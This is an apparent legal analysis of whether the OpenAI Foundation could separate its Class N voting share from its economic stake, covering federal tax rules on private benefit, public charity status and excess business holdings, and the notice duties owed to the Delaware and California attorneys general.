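The old structure was acceptable under these rules because the nonprofit was in charge. In *Plumstead Theatre Society v. Commissioner* (1980), a theatre charity also raised money for a play by bringing in investors as limited partners. The charity kept its exemption partly because the investors had no say in how it ran its affairs. If OpenAI's nonprofit had handed control of the partnership to investors, it would have risked the same result as the charity in *Redlands*.

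A corporation is taxed separately on its own profits, and its stockholders do not carry on its business merely because they own shares. For example, a university that owns shares in a carmaker is not in the business of making cars. The main exceptions are a corporation with no real business of its own and one whose parent runs it so closely that it is only the parent's instrument.

OpenAI's business has been a corporation since October 2025, so federal tax law probably no longer requires the Foundation to control it. The Foundation could probably keep its tax exemption while holding 22% of the company without special voting rights. This is an inference, because the IRS does not appear to have published a ruling on the new structure and the hospital cases did not involve ordinary corporate stock. The Foundation's promises to California about control are a separate matter.

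Some lawyers would be more cautious. Soon after the Tax Court's decision, Woods (1999), in *IRS Wins Redlands Case*, advised charities to re-examine their corporate joint ventures as well as their partnerships. The IRS has also applied its concern about control outside partnerships. Health Law Advisor's *Hospital Involved in Joint Venture with For-Profit Entity Loses Tax-Exempt Status* describes a charity that leased its hospital to a business and gradually gave up control of the hospital's operations. The charity lost its exemption even though the lease included a clause about care for the poor. But giving up control of its own hospital is different from owning shares in a company that runs one.

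Changing the legal form does not remove the limit on private benefit. Class N is still the Foundation's property, and giving it away would be the Foundation's own act. The U.S. Tax Court warned in *Redlands* that private control over a charity's assets can amount to using them for private purposes. Whoever receives the votes must therefore use them for the mission, even if the company's business is not legally the Foundation's activity.

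A split could also leave the Foundation too dependent on the company. In *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), a group of for-profit companies had no formal control over a nonprofit that ran their training courses. But they set its fees, supplied its managers and licensed its course material, and the court found that the nonprofit was their instrument. After a split, the Foundation would still be entitled to free staff and technology from a company it no longer controlled. The comparison is only partial, because this support would flow from the company to the charity rather than from the charity to the company. The risk would grow if the staff supplied by the company chose the Foundation's grants and steered them towards customers for OpenAI's products.

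After a split, the IRS might also compare the Foundation's grants with its wealth. In a 1967 ruling that the IRS guide summarises, a family-controlled foundation lost its exemption because its assets earned no income, which kept it from doing charitable work in proportion to its wealth. That foundation had also helped the family with its financial affairs, which is an important difference. But the OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion of spending was about half of 1% of the value of its stake in March 2026, and that ratio would be harder to defend once the Foundation no longer oversaw the company.

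### Four possible recipients

The safest recipient is an independent charity with the same mission, whose directors have never worked for the company, invested in it or sold it anything. The public would be the main beneficiary. The directors would receive reasonable pay for their work, which the law allows, and investors might gain if the market reacted well to the change. Both gains would be incidental. Section 4958 would not normally apply, because the IRS does not treat another 501(c)(3) charity as a disqualified person.

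Charitable status would not protect a recipient that passed the benefit on to insiders, because section 4958 also covers indirect transfers through an intermediary. The terms of the gift should therefore forbid the charity from selling the votes or tying its directors' pay to the company's share price. Otherwise the directors could profit from releasing a model too early, even though they owned no stock.

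A trust run by the company's current directors would be much harder to defend. Nine of them also sit on the Foundation's board, which makes them insiders at both organizations. The directors would gain the power to keep their own seats, along with any fees and business advantages those seats bring. This gain would not be incidental, because the mission does not require these particular people to hold the votes.

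Section 4958 is hard to apply to a purpose trust, because a trust usually becomes a disqualified person when insiders own more than 35% of the beneficial interest, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries. The IRS could still tax a benefit that reached the directors indirectly, or argue that their control of the trust made it a disqualified person. The Foundation could solve most of the problem by giving independent trustees a majority and letting an outside body, such as a court, fill vacancies. It could also exclude anyone who had served on its own board in the previous five years, the period section 4958 covers.

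If the trust were not a charity, the Foundation would face another difficulty. A 1968 IRS ruling allows charities to give money to organisations that are not exempt, as long as the charities keep control over its use and make sure it serves charitable purposes. If the same rule applies to gifts of stock, the Foundation could give Class N to a non-charitable trust only with a binding charitable restriction and some continuing power to enforce it. These conditions might weaken the separation that the split was meant to create.

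If investors could dismiss the trustees at will, the investors would be the main private beneficiaries, because they would receive most of any rise in the company's value. Trustees who expected to lose their posts after an expensive decision might protect the share price even if no one told them to. As in *est of Hawaii*, the absence of formal control would not rule out private benefit.

Most investors would not be disqualified persons, because owning stock in the company gives them no influence over the Foundation. The penalty taxes would not apply to the people who gained most, so the IRS would have to challenge the Foundation's exemption instead. American Campaign Academy lost its case over this kind of benefit to outsiders.

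Even a charitable vote-holder needs some way to remove trustees who abuse its power, and Fried and Reiter's criticism of the 2023 board shows why investors want the power to dismiss them. But this need justifies dismissal for misconduct, not for costing investors money. The Foundation could let investors bring evidence of misconduct to a court or an attorney general, who would decide whether to remove a trustee. An independent body would then choose the replacement. With those limits, any benefit to investors would probably be incidental, because the charity needs a way to remove such trustees anyway.

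A body run by the company's executives would be the worst choice. The executives would choose the directors who set their pay and can dismiss them, and any executive with stock could also gain from looser oversight. Sam Altman is a disqualified person because he is a director of the Foundation, and its 2024 tax return also names him as president and chief executive. Other executives might be disqualified persons if they had substantial influence over the Foundation, but working for the company would not be enough by itself.

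Better pay rules would not fix this arrangement, because executives would still control their own supervisors. If they owned the body, as in the $10 billion example, they could avoid an excess benefit by paying full value, but the Foundation would still have sold the executives its power over them. The only convincing fix is to give independent people a clear majority and let executives advise without voting.

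### Whether protecting management is itself a private benefit

Critics could object that even a transfer that involves no money may benefit the people who run the company. In *American Campaign Academy*, the Tax Court defined private benefit to include "privilege" as well as profit. Keeping a powerful job is a privilege, and the Foundation's directors could secure theirs by choosing a vote-holder that would never replace them. On this view, the split would confer a private benefit even if the trustees were unpaid and could never sell the share.

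Defenders could reply that somebody must hold the votes, and that a secure position is not automatically improper. The ruling on Fred Kirby's board seats in *Oberly* supports the general point that holding office is not the same as taking a charity's property, though it did not apply federal tax law. A secure position is also hard to value, so even if it counted as a private benefit, the IRS might not be able to calculate an excess benefit under section 4958.

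The reply is strongest for independent trustees, who need protection from dismissal to make decisions that investors and executives dislike. That protection is therefore a necessary part of the arrangement. The same argument does not apply to the company's managers, because the mission does not depend on keeping them in office. If the split made managers harder to remove, the Foundation would have to show why it could not have achieved the same public benefit without that effect.

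The Foundation's directors can currently keep themselves on the company's board, and transferring its votes to outsiders with no ties to them would reduce that private advantage. For this argument to be credible, disinterested directors or an outside panel would need to choose the first trustees, and the Foundation could not promise a seat or a job to anyone involved in the decision.

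## Whether the Foundation is a public charity or a private foundation

The limits on private benefit apply to every charity, but the federal cap on how much of a business a charity may own applies only to private foundations. The Foundation can therefore keep its votes and shares together as long as it remains a public charity. If it became a private foundation, it would probably have to give up the votes.

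### How the tax code sorts charities

Section 509 of the tax code makes every 501(c)(3) organisation a private foundation unless it fits an exception based on its work, its donors or its ties to other public charities. Aprill, a senior scholar in residence at the University of California, Los Angeles, concludes that the Foundation still qualifies for an exception, despite speculation after the restructuring that it had become a private foundation.

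The Foundation appears to qualify as a public charity because of its donors. In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI completed the schedule for charities with broad public support. A charity qualifies this way if public support is at least one-third of its total support over five years. Total support includes gifts, interest and dividends, but only the gifts count as public support. Each donor's gifts count only up to 2% of total support, except that gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full.

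From 2020 to 2024, the nonprofit received $7,693,730 in gifts and $1,175,096 in investment income, so public support was 86.75% of the total. Nearly all the gifts came in 2020 and 2023. The cap on how much of one donor's giving could count as public support was about $177,000, but the return excludes no gifts for exceeding it, so the money presumably came from other public charities or from many smaller donors.

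Less than $8 million in gifts therefore determines the tax class of a charity with $167 billion in assets. This can happen because the test counts money received, not wealth, and leaves out capital gains. The Foundation's shares could rise by $100 billion, and it could sell some at a profit, without changing the percentage. The shares it received in the restructuring probably don't count as support either, because they replaced rights it already had.

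### What could change the Foundation's class

Interest does count, and the Foundation now handles much more cash. It has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* report on its finances. If it sells shares to pay for grants, any interest the proceeds earn in the bank enters the calculation.

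Only about $9 million of interest in 2026 would bring the Foundation's public support down to one-third of its total support, leaving 2025 aside and assuming no gifts in 2026. The 2026 tax return will cover 2022 to 2026, and from 2022 to 2024 gifts came to about $5.03 million and investment income to about $1.07 million. At 4% interest, $225 million would earn $9 million in a year. If the Foundation held $1 billion for a year at the same rate, public support would fall to about 11%.

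Dividends would have a larger effect. A 1% dividend on a $275 billion stake would be $2.75 billion a year, though fast-growing technology companies rarely pay one.

Gifts from the company could also lower the percentage. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. Press reports on the 2025 return do not explain where the other $27 million came from. If the company donated it, the whole gift would count toward total support, but only about $660,000 would count as public support. Public support for 2021 to 2025 would then be about 17%, before counting any other income for 2025.

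A charity with public support between 10% and one-third can still qualify as a public charity if it works steadily to attract public donations and has other features of a public institution, such as a board that represents the community. The Foundation would have trouble showing this for 2024, when it spent nothing on fundraising and received $4,433 in gifts. But a charity becomes a private foundation only after failing to qualify two years in a row. The Foundation qualified for 2024, so the earliest year it could become a private foundation is 2026.

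The Foundation could also raise more money. If it earned $40 million in interest every year, it would need about $100 million of public support over five years, with no more than $6 million counted from any ordinary donor. It could probably raise that much, given the many wealthy people and companies around it. Competent planning can therefore avoid reclassification, unless the company starts to pay dividends or the Foundation moves much of its wealth into investments that do.

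### The limit on owning a business

Congress created the two classes in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Wealthy families had been giving shares to foundations they controlled, deducting the gifts and continuing to run the business, while charity sometimes received very little. The Act required private foundations to spend more, banned most dealings with their insiders and limited their ownership of businesses. Because of the ownership limit, the Kirby charity in *Oberly* had to part with most of its Alleghany shares. Transition rules, which the IRS (2024) still publishes, let foundations that already owned businesses in May 1969 reduce their holdings over decades. OpenAI's nonprofit dates from 2015, so it cannot use those rules.

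Under *26 USC 4943*, a private foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage its disqualified persons hold. For this rule, these include large donors, some related foundations, and the kinds of directors, relatives and companies that count under section 4958. Anything above the limit is an excess business holding. In an IRS (2010) example, a foundation holds 30 of a company's 100 votes and two disqualified persons together hold 10, so the foundation may keep 10 votes and has an excess of 20.

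The limit rises to 35% if the foundation can prove that someone other than its insiders has effective control of the company. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS compared two companies in which outsiders held 65% of the votes. At one, a single outsider held a majority of the stock and could elect the board, so the higher limit applied. At the other, the 65% was spread among many individuals with no agreement on how to vote, so nobody had effective control and the limit stayed at 20%.

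A private foundation may also hold any amount of non-voting stock, as long as its disqualified persons together hold no more than 20% of the votes, or 35% if an outsider has effective control. The foundation's own votes do not count towards these limits. The Foundation's warrant would not count as stock until the company issued shares under it.

### How Class N would count

Treasury Regulation section 53.4943-3, which contains these examples, measures voting stock by its power to elect directors. Suppose one class of stock elects three of a company's eight directors and a foundation owns a fifth of that class. The class has 37.5% of the votes, so the foundation has 7.5%, whatever its shares are worth.

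If Class N elects the whole board, a private foundation that owned it would hold 100% of the votes with less than a quarter of the equity. If other stock also carries votes and Class N has only a bare majority, say 51%, the Foundation would also hold about 22% of the remaining votes through its ordinary shares, for a total of about 62%. Both totals are more than three times the limit.

Requiring a special majority for unusual decisions, such as changing a company's charter, does not affect the measurement. The Foundation's vetoes would therefore not count as votes. The stockholders' power to remove directors probably wouldn't either, because the regulation refers only to elections.

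But the Foundation could comply by giving up Class N alone. If its ordinary shares have no vote in elections, they are non-voting stock and the Foundation may keep them all. If they do vote, they carry about 11% of the votes in the 51% example, which is below 20%. In both cases, the Foundation's insiders must not hold too many votes themselves.

The tax for keeping an excess holding is 10% of its value each year. The regulation's examples still use 5%, the rate before Congress doubled it in 2006. If a foundation still has the excess when the correction period ends, it owes another 200% of the holding's value. If Class N were worth $10 billion, the Foundation would owe $1 billion a year and eventually another $20 billion.

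A foundation normally has five years to dispose of excess holdings that it did not buy, and the IRS can allow five more for unusually large gifts. But the U.S. Code grants the five years after "a change in the holdings", and a charity does not acquire anything by losing its public status. The Foundation would need an IRS ruling before relying on this period.

Congress added an exception in 2018 to accommodate Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. To qualify, a foundation must own all of a company's voting stock without having bought any of it, and the company must promptly give all its net operating income to charity. Most of the foundation's directors must also be people who are not directors or officers of the company. OpenAI might meet the ownership condition if only Class N shares carried votes. It would fail the other two, because the company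 has investors who expect a return and nine of the Foundation's ten directors sit on the company's board.

### How a split would change the result

The table shows how the business-holdings rule would apply if the Foundation became a private foundation, assuming that Class N has between 51% and 100% of the votes for directors and that other insiders have few.

| Arrangement | The Foundation's share of the votes | What it would have to give up |
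|---|---|---|
| Present structure | 62% to 100% | Class N |
| Split, with an independent vote-holder | 0% to 11% | Nothing |
| Split, with a private foundation under the same control | 0% to 11% | Its ordinary shares |
| Voting trust or proxy | 62% to 100% | Class N |
| Reverse split | 51% to 100% | Class N |

An independent vote-holder would solve the Foundation's problem completely. Because the vote-holder would have effective control of the company, the higher 35% limit would also apply to the Foundation. The higher limit could matter if a large investor counted as an insider, or "disqualified person". Suppose Microsoft had given the Foundation enough money to count as one and held about 23% of the ordinary votes. If the ordinary votes made up 49% of all votes, Microsoft and the Foundation would together have about 22%, which is over the lower limit but well under the higher one.

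The result is very different if the same people run both bodies, because section 4946(a)(1)(H) makes a private foundation a disqualified person if the people who control it also control the foundation under examination. The vote-holder's votes would then use up the Foundation's whole allowance, and the Foundation could not keep its ordinary shares even if they had no votes. The first tax would be 10% of $275 billion, or $27.5 billion a year, so the Foundation would have been better off keeping Class N.

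A related foundation also counts if the same donors supplied nearly all the money for both. The IRS could argue that the nonprofit's early donors indirectly funded the vote-holder, because Class N came from the organisation they funded. Separate directors would therefore help a lot but might not settle the question.

The Foundation would have to keep checking how much OpenAI stock its insiders own. The IRS's *Reg. 53.4943-2 Imposition of Tax on Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundations* gives the example of a foundation that sends a yearly questionnaire to its managers, large donors and related foundations, asking what they own in the businesses in which it holds stock. After a listing, OpenAI's stock would change hands daily, and such checks would be the only way to know whether insiders had bought enough of it to cause a problem.

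Section 4946(a)(1)(H) covers only private foundations, so a vote-holder that was a public charity would generally not be a disqualified person, even if it shared some directors with the Foundation. The vote-holder's own tax class therefore affects what the Foundation may keep.

The Foundation could also keep a few votes. In the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* (2017), a foundation planned to stay within the 20% limit with two classes of voting shares that elected different numbers of directors, and a third class with no vote. Such rulings protect only the taxpayer who asks for them, but OpenAI could use a similar design. For example, on a board of ten, the vote-holder could appoint eight directors and the Foundation two. The company would have to amend its certificate to allow this.

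### Voting trusts, proxies and rights to take the share back

A voting trust would not bring the Foundation under the limit. Section 4943 attributes stock in a trust to its beneficiaries, and the Foundation would remain the beneficial owner of Class N. A proxy would not work either, because the Foundation would still own the share, and the regulation measures the power the share carries regardless of who votes it.

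The definition of effective control is broader and covers control through voting trusts and contracts. The regulation gives more weight to the "reality of control" than to its form. A proxy could therefore give someone else effective control and raise the limit to 35%, but the Foundation would still own stock with 62% to 100% of the votes.

Even an outright transfer could fail if the Foundation kept too strong a right to recover the Class N share. Under the regulation on indirect ownership, the IRS treats a foundation as the owner of any business interest that the foundation has the power to direct to itself or to a disqualified person. This rule would cover a right to reclaim the share at will. It would be safer if the right applied only after a court found that the vote-holder had abandoned the mission, because the Foundation could not then use it on its own. Having the court send the share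 to another independent charity would be safer still.

### The vote-holder's own tax class

If the vote-holder were itself a private foundation, it would have the same problem that the Foundation had just escaped. It would own 51% to 100% of the votes, when the limit is 20%. Within five years of the gift, it would have to comply by giving up the only asset it was created to hold.

The vote-holder would have one good counterargument, which is that its Class N share is a program-related investment. The regulations do not count these as business holdings. A program-related investment is one that a foundation makes mainly to carry out its charitable purpose, with no significant aim of earning income or a gain. Class N carries control and perhaps almost no money, so the share fits this description fairly well if its holder owns no other shares in the company. It fits much less well in the Foundation's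 hands, because the Foundation also has a $275 billion stake whose value the votes could affect. The IRS does not appear to have ruled on whether this exception covers a share that controls a large commercial company, so the vote-holder would want a ruling before the transfer.

The vote-holder would avoid the issue if it were a public charity. A new charity with one donor usually fails the public support test because of the 2% cap, but the cap does not apply to grants from another publicly supported charity. If the Foundation kept its current classification and paid the vote-holder's budget every year, those grants could count in full. But the vote-holder would then depend on the Foundation for its income.

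An endowment would give the vote-holder more independence but could end its public charity status. Suppose the Foundation gave it $2.75 billion at the start, and the money earned $110 million a year. The gift would count as public support for five years. After that, almost all of the vote-holder's support would be investment income, and it would become a private foundation unless it found other donors or qualified for another exception.

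It could instead be a supporting organisation. Since 2006, the business-holdings rule has also covered some supporting organisations, which the schedule in the Foundation's return identifies as certain Type II organisations and all Type III organisations that are not "functionally integrated" with the charities they support. The limit does not apply to Type I organisations, so a vote-holder could keep Class N and still count as a public charity if several universities appointed most of its directors.

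A Type III organisation would find it harder to avoid the rule. To be functionally integrated through its own activities, it must do work that the supported charities would otherwise do themselves, and few universities would otherwise choose an AI company's directors. If it failed this test, it would also have to distribute the greater of 85% of its adjusted income or 3.5% of the value of its investment assets each year. On a share worth $10 billion, 3.5% is about $345 million after a small allowance for cash. The vote-holder could argue that it uses Class N to carry out its charitable work and does not hold it as an investment. Without an agreement from the IRS, however, it would risk a bill that it had no income to pay.

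The business-holdings rule would not apply to a social welfare organisation or a non-charitable purpose trust, because neither is a private foundation. This gives the Foundation a tax reason to choose a recipient under weaker supervision. The advantage is least secure for a trust whose document repeats OpenAI's mission, because the private foundation rules could apply to it under section 4947 if a court found its purpose charitable.

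### The payout rule and the ban on self-dealing

Private foundations must also distribute about 5% of the value of their investment assets each year, and they have until the end of the following year to do it. That would be about $8.4 billion based on the Foundation's $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, or $13.75 billion based on the November estimate of its ordinary shares alone. The Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about 0.025% of its year-end assets. The $1 billion it has approved in the past eight months is less than an eighth of $8.4 billion.

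If a private foundation distributes too little, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and another 100% if it still fails to make up the difference after notice from the IRS. The Foundation could meet the requirement by giving shares to other charities, so it would not need to find $13.75 billion in cash. But if it met the requirement entirely with shares every year and the company issued no new stock, its stake would fall from 22% to about 13% in ten years. If it sold shares, its gains would be subject to the 1.39% tax on private foundations' investment income.

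Critics of the present structure want some of these effects. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, who was concerned that such a large charity calls itself a foundation but has no duty to pay out its resources. The coalition Eyes on OpenAI planned to press the Foundation to diversify, in case a fall in AI valuations wiped out much of its wealth. The payout rule would address Howard's concern directly but do less for diversification, because the Foundation could give away 5% a year and keep the rest of its assets in OpenAI.

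The self-dealing rule in section 4941 is stricter than the excess benefit rule for public charities, which allows an insider (a "disqualified person") to deal with a charity at a fair price. A private foundation generally may not sell to, buy from, lend to or borrow from an insider at any price, although it may pay an insider reasonable compensation for services such as legal work. The insider owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year, and another 200% if the parties do not undo the deal in time.

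The company could easily become a disqualified person by counting as a large donor. A business does so if its gifts to a foundation exceed both $5,000 and 2% of all the contributions the foundation has received. The company has promised the Foundation free staff and technology, and gifts of money or property on top of that could pass these thresholds quickly. The law would still let the company provide free help for charitable work. But the Foundation could not then buy OpenAI products for the groups it funds, and it could sell shares back to the company only in an offer open to every holder of that class on the same terms.

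In a split, a private foundation could not sell the Class N share to its own directors or to a company they controlled, even for full value. It could give the share to another charity, because the self-dealing rule does not treat 501(c)(3) organisations of this kind as disqualified persons. A sister foundation can therefore be a disqualified person under the business-holdings rule but not under the self-dealing rule, so lawyers would have to check each transfer under both.

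### Why the strictest rules favour a split

Eldar and Orberg, two legal scholars who compare European, British and American law, find that American law strictly limits private foundations but lets other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against the influence of outside investors. The Foundation falls under the more lenient rules. Its tax class gives it no reason to separate its votes from its shares, and it has no required level of grants and faces no general ban on dealing with the company.

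If the Foundation became a private foundation, it would face the rules least favourable to its present structure, and its incentives would reverse to favour a split. Holding the whole economic stake with Class N would become very expensive, while holding the same stake without Class N would be lawful.

The private foundation rules are a much bigger obstacle to a reverse split. The Foundation would keep Class N and remain over the limit on business holdings. The new grantmaker could also be unable to keep the ordinary shares because of the Foundation's votes, since a private foundation that provides most of another foundation's money counts as its large donor and therefore as its disqualified person. If the Foundation stayed a public charity, neither problem would arise, and even a grantmaker that was a private foundation could hold the whole 22% stake, subject to the payout and self-dealing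 rules.

The Foundation is therefore freer to choose between a split and a reverse split while it is still a public charity. A board that expected dividends or substantial interest would have a tax reason to separate the votes from the shares before that income arrived.

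## Review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act before the Foundation makes a mistake, while tax penalties mostly come afterward. They can do so because the Foundation has promised to notify them before certain changes in its control of the company. Neither official has a contractual right to refuse a separation of the Foundation's votes from its shares, but either could ask a court to stop it.

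### Where each office gets its power

Delaware has authority over the Foundation because the Foundation is incorporated there, regardless of where it has its offices or keeps its money. The state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's are "all of humanity". She protects their interests by suing in the Court of Chancery, as one of her predecessors did in *Oberly* over the Kirby charity's exchange of shares.

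This power does not ensure that the attorney general hears about a deal in time. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 in response to press reports that it might become a for-profit company. She asked to review the terms of any such transaction before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024).

California's authority comes from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which lets the attorney general investigate charities' transactions, demand records and sue. The Act covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California. The Foundation has its headquarters in San Francisco and agreed in its memorandum with the California Attorney General that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California", so it could hardly deny that the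 Act applies.

It is less certain which state's law a California court would apply. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts judge how directors run a corporation by the law of the state where it is incorporated. The groups that petitioned California in April 2025 argued that this doctrine did not protect OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers left the question open, saying in a footnote to their reply that there was no point in arguing it while the company was cooperating with both offices. The memorandum later described the directors' duties as arising under Delaware law. A California judge would therefore probably apply *Oberly* to their conduct, though California reserved its rights and could still argue that its own rules govern charitable assets held in the state.

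A split could also change the reach of each state's power. Section 169 of the Delaware General Corporation Law treats the stock of a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware for questions of title and court jurisdiction. Delaware's courts could therefore hear cases about the Class N share even if the vote-holder were based elsewhere. California's position would be weaker if the vote-holder were based in New York and owned only that share. Choosing the board of a San Francisco company might count as doing business in California, but the state would probably want the vote-holder to register there before the transfer.

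### Whether California's notice statute applies

Section 5913 of California's Corporations Code requires a charity to notify the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. No notice is needed if the deal is part of the charity's usual activities or the attorney general waives the requirement.

Section 5913 applies to a "corporation", which in that part of the California code normally means a nonprofit public benefit corporation organised under California law. (This is a charity, unlike a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a business.) The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so the section probably does not apply to it.

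The memorandum is consistent with this reading. It cites the Supervision Act as the source of the state's authority and does not mention section 5913. It records that the state received notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October 2025. OpenAI closed the deal on 28 October, 18 days after the first notice. If section 5913 had covered the restructuring, the attorney general would have had to waive at least part of the waiting period.

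Even if a court applied section 5913, the Class N share might not be "substantially all" of the Foundation's assets. If it is worth $9 billion to $26 billion and the ordinary shares are worth $200 billion, it is about 4% to 12% of the total. A court might give more weight to the share's role in the mission than to its price, but the Foundation would have a reasonable argument that notice was not required. It could not make that argument about a reverse split, which would give away nearly all its wealth.

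### The clause on giving up Class N

Since the statute probably does not apply, the Foundation's duty to warn California depends on the memorandum. Paragraph 2 leaves the decision to relinquish Class N, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. Both sides evidently foresaw that the Foundation might give up the share, so giving it up would not automatically breach the memorandum. The clause also helps the Foundation resist investors or company executives who want to make the decision for it.

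But the clause does not give the state's consent in advance. Other paragraphs require the Foundation's directors to advance the mission and the Foundation to carry out its charitable purpose. The memorandum also reserves all the attorney general's rights and does not determine either side's rights in any other transaction. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the share, but the state can still challenge that decision in court.

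### Which transfers require notice

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice "before consenting to" any of these events:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's certificate;
- an amendment to the certificate that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of Class N;
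- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

An outright transfer of the share does not amend the certificate. Whether it is a change of control is less clear, because the memorandum does not define that term. The Foundation could argue that it "consents" only to what the company proposes, such as a merger, and not to giving away its own property. It could also argue that "change of control" means a sale of the company, like the "deemed liquidation event" that requires the Foundation's approval under paragraph 7.

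These arguments are weak. Whoever holds Class N chooses the company's board, so transferring it would be a change of control in the ordinary sense. The memorandum uses "deemed liquidation event" in one paragraph and "change of control" in another, which suggests that the terms have different meanings. The Foundation's reading would also require notice before a modest cut to the rights of Class N but not before a gift of the whole share. A court would probably find that the Foundation had to give notice. The Foundation would gain little from withholding it, since a surprise transfer would invite a lawsuit.

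If the company had to amend its certificate to give the Class N rights to the vote-holder, the need for notice could depend on when it did so. An amendment before the transfer would remove the Foundation's own right to appoint directors, so the Foundation would clearly have to give notice. After the transfer, the Foundation would hold no Class N shares and would probably have no consent to give. The Foundation should therefore describe both steps in a single notice, even if the amendment will come later.

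A voting trust would usually count as a change of control too, because the trustee would choose the directors. The Foundation could reply that it remained the beneficial owner and would eventually get the share back. This would be more persuasive if the trustees were the Foundation's own directors, but then the trust would do little to separate voting from ownership.

An irrevocable proxy or a binding voting contract leaves the share in the Foundation's name, so the case for notice depends on who actually chooses the board. If the Foundation must vote as someone else instructs for ten years, control has changed in practice. A proxy that the Foundation can cancel at any time probably does not change control, at least until the Foundation becomes unwilling to cancel it.

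| Version | Change of control? | Amendment that cuts the Foundation's rights? | Notice to California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright transfer of Class N | Probably | Only if the certificate must change | Probably |
| Cancellation and reissue | Probably | Only if the certificate must change | Probably |
| Voting trust with an independent trustee | Probably | No | Probably |
| Irrevocable proxy or voting contract | Probably | No | Probably |
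| Revocable proxy | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| Reverse split | No | No | No |

The last row shows a gap in the memorandum: the Foundation could give away all its ordinary shares without having to notify California under paragraph 19. Not For Private Gain raises a smaller version of this concern. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, but has not clarified whether its own contribution might come from the Foundation's shares. If it did, the Foundation would have much to explain about its charitable purpose, but paragraph 19 would not require an explanation in advance.

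A split that moved the authority over safety would involve separate notice duties. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how many days in advance. The state must also promptly receive any material amendment to the safety contract between the Foundation and the company. The Foundation could owe this notice even if it kept Class N and transferred only the contract.

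### How Delaware's terms compare

Delaware recorded its terms in a Statement of No Objection, and most of them match California's paragraph by paragraph. According to Not For Private Gain, both documents require the same 21-day notice for transactions that narrow the Foundation's rights over the company. The only difference the group identifies in the notice duty is that Delaware does not require notice before a headquarters moves out of California.

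The Delaware Department of Justice's press release summarises the duty more broadly, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". An outright transfer of Class N or a voting trust would easily fit that description. If the Foundation argued that the Statement's detailed wording did not cover its plan, Jennings could cite the press release as evidence of what her office thought it had secured, although the release cannot replace the Statement's terms.

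The form of the documents may matter in a dispute. California has a signed agreement that it can ask a court to enforce. Delaware's document is, by its title, a decision by Attorney General Jennings not to object, which she made subject to conditions. If the Foundation ignored those conditions, she could rely on that in court, but her safer case would be that the directors had breached their duties under Delaware law. According to Obsolete, both offices reserved the right to go to court.

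### How a filing would proceed

Notice is not a request for permission in either state. The memorandum requires the Foundation's "prior written approval" for six acts by the company, so its drafters knew how to create a veto, but they gave the attorney general only notice. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", which suggests that the state would reach a conclusion about the plan, but it does not require the Foundation to follow it.

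The Foundation would probably begin with informal talks. Members of its Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. If the board raised the idea at one of these meetings, it could learn which recipients the state would oppose before paying lawyers to draft the documents.

The formal notice must include all the material facts that the state needs to evaluate the plan. For a split, these would presumably include:

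- the transfer agreement and any amendment to the company's certificate;
- the vote-holder's founding documents, budget and first directors;
- those directors' ties to OpenAI and its investors;
- a written estimate of what control is worth;
- the record of how disinterested Foundation directors made the decision;
- what would happen to the safety contract.

The Foundation should prepare the notice with its own lawyers. In 2025, a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating businesses signed the memorandum on the Foundation's behalf. Repeating that arrangement would be awkward if the Foundation separated its votes from its shares, because the company would have its own interest in who received the votes.

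The 21 days begin when the attorney general's office receives a complete notice. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend or holiday counts as filed on the next business day. If the Foundation delivered a complete notice at 5:30 p.m. on Friday, 8 January 2027, it would count as filed on Monday, 11 January, and the Foundation could consent no earlier than 1 February.

"Consenting" could mean the board's vote, the signing of the transfer agreement or the transfer itself, so the safest course is to file before the final board vote. If the directors need a signed agreement first, they could make it conditional on a further vote after the state's review.

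California can hire experts to examine the plan. The Foundation must pay their reasonable costs and the attorney general's own direct costs, including administrative ones. The memorandum sets no dollar limit, but the costs may not exceed what the review reasonably requires. Delaware has a similar right, according to Not For Private Gain. The two offices coordinated their reviews of the restructuring and could share some of the work here.

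California can also ask for more information, which the Foundation must supply promptly. Such a request does not expressly pause the 21-day period. But an incomplete notice does not count as filed, so if the answer revealed that the notice had left out an important fact, the state could argue that the 21 days had never started. This gives the attorney general some power to delay a split. The Foundation can best protect itself by erring toward sending too much information.

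A serious review would probably take much longer than 21 days. Jennings opened her review of the restructuring on 9 October 2024 and announced her decision on 28 October 2025. California received formal notice of the restructuring only in the last few weeks of that process. For a split, the 21 days would likewise work best as a final check on terms the parties had already discussed.

At the end of the period, the attorney general might say that he does not object, perhaps on conditions. If he says nothing, the Foundation could go ahead, but the memorandum does not treat silence as approval, and the state could still sue later. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that had required notice, so no known filing shows how either office would handle one.

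### What the states could ask a court to do

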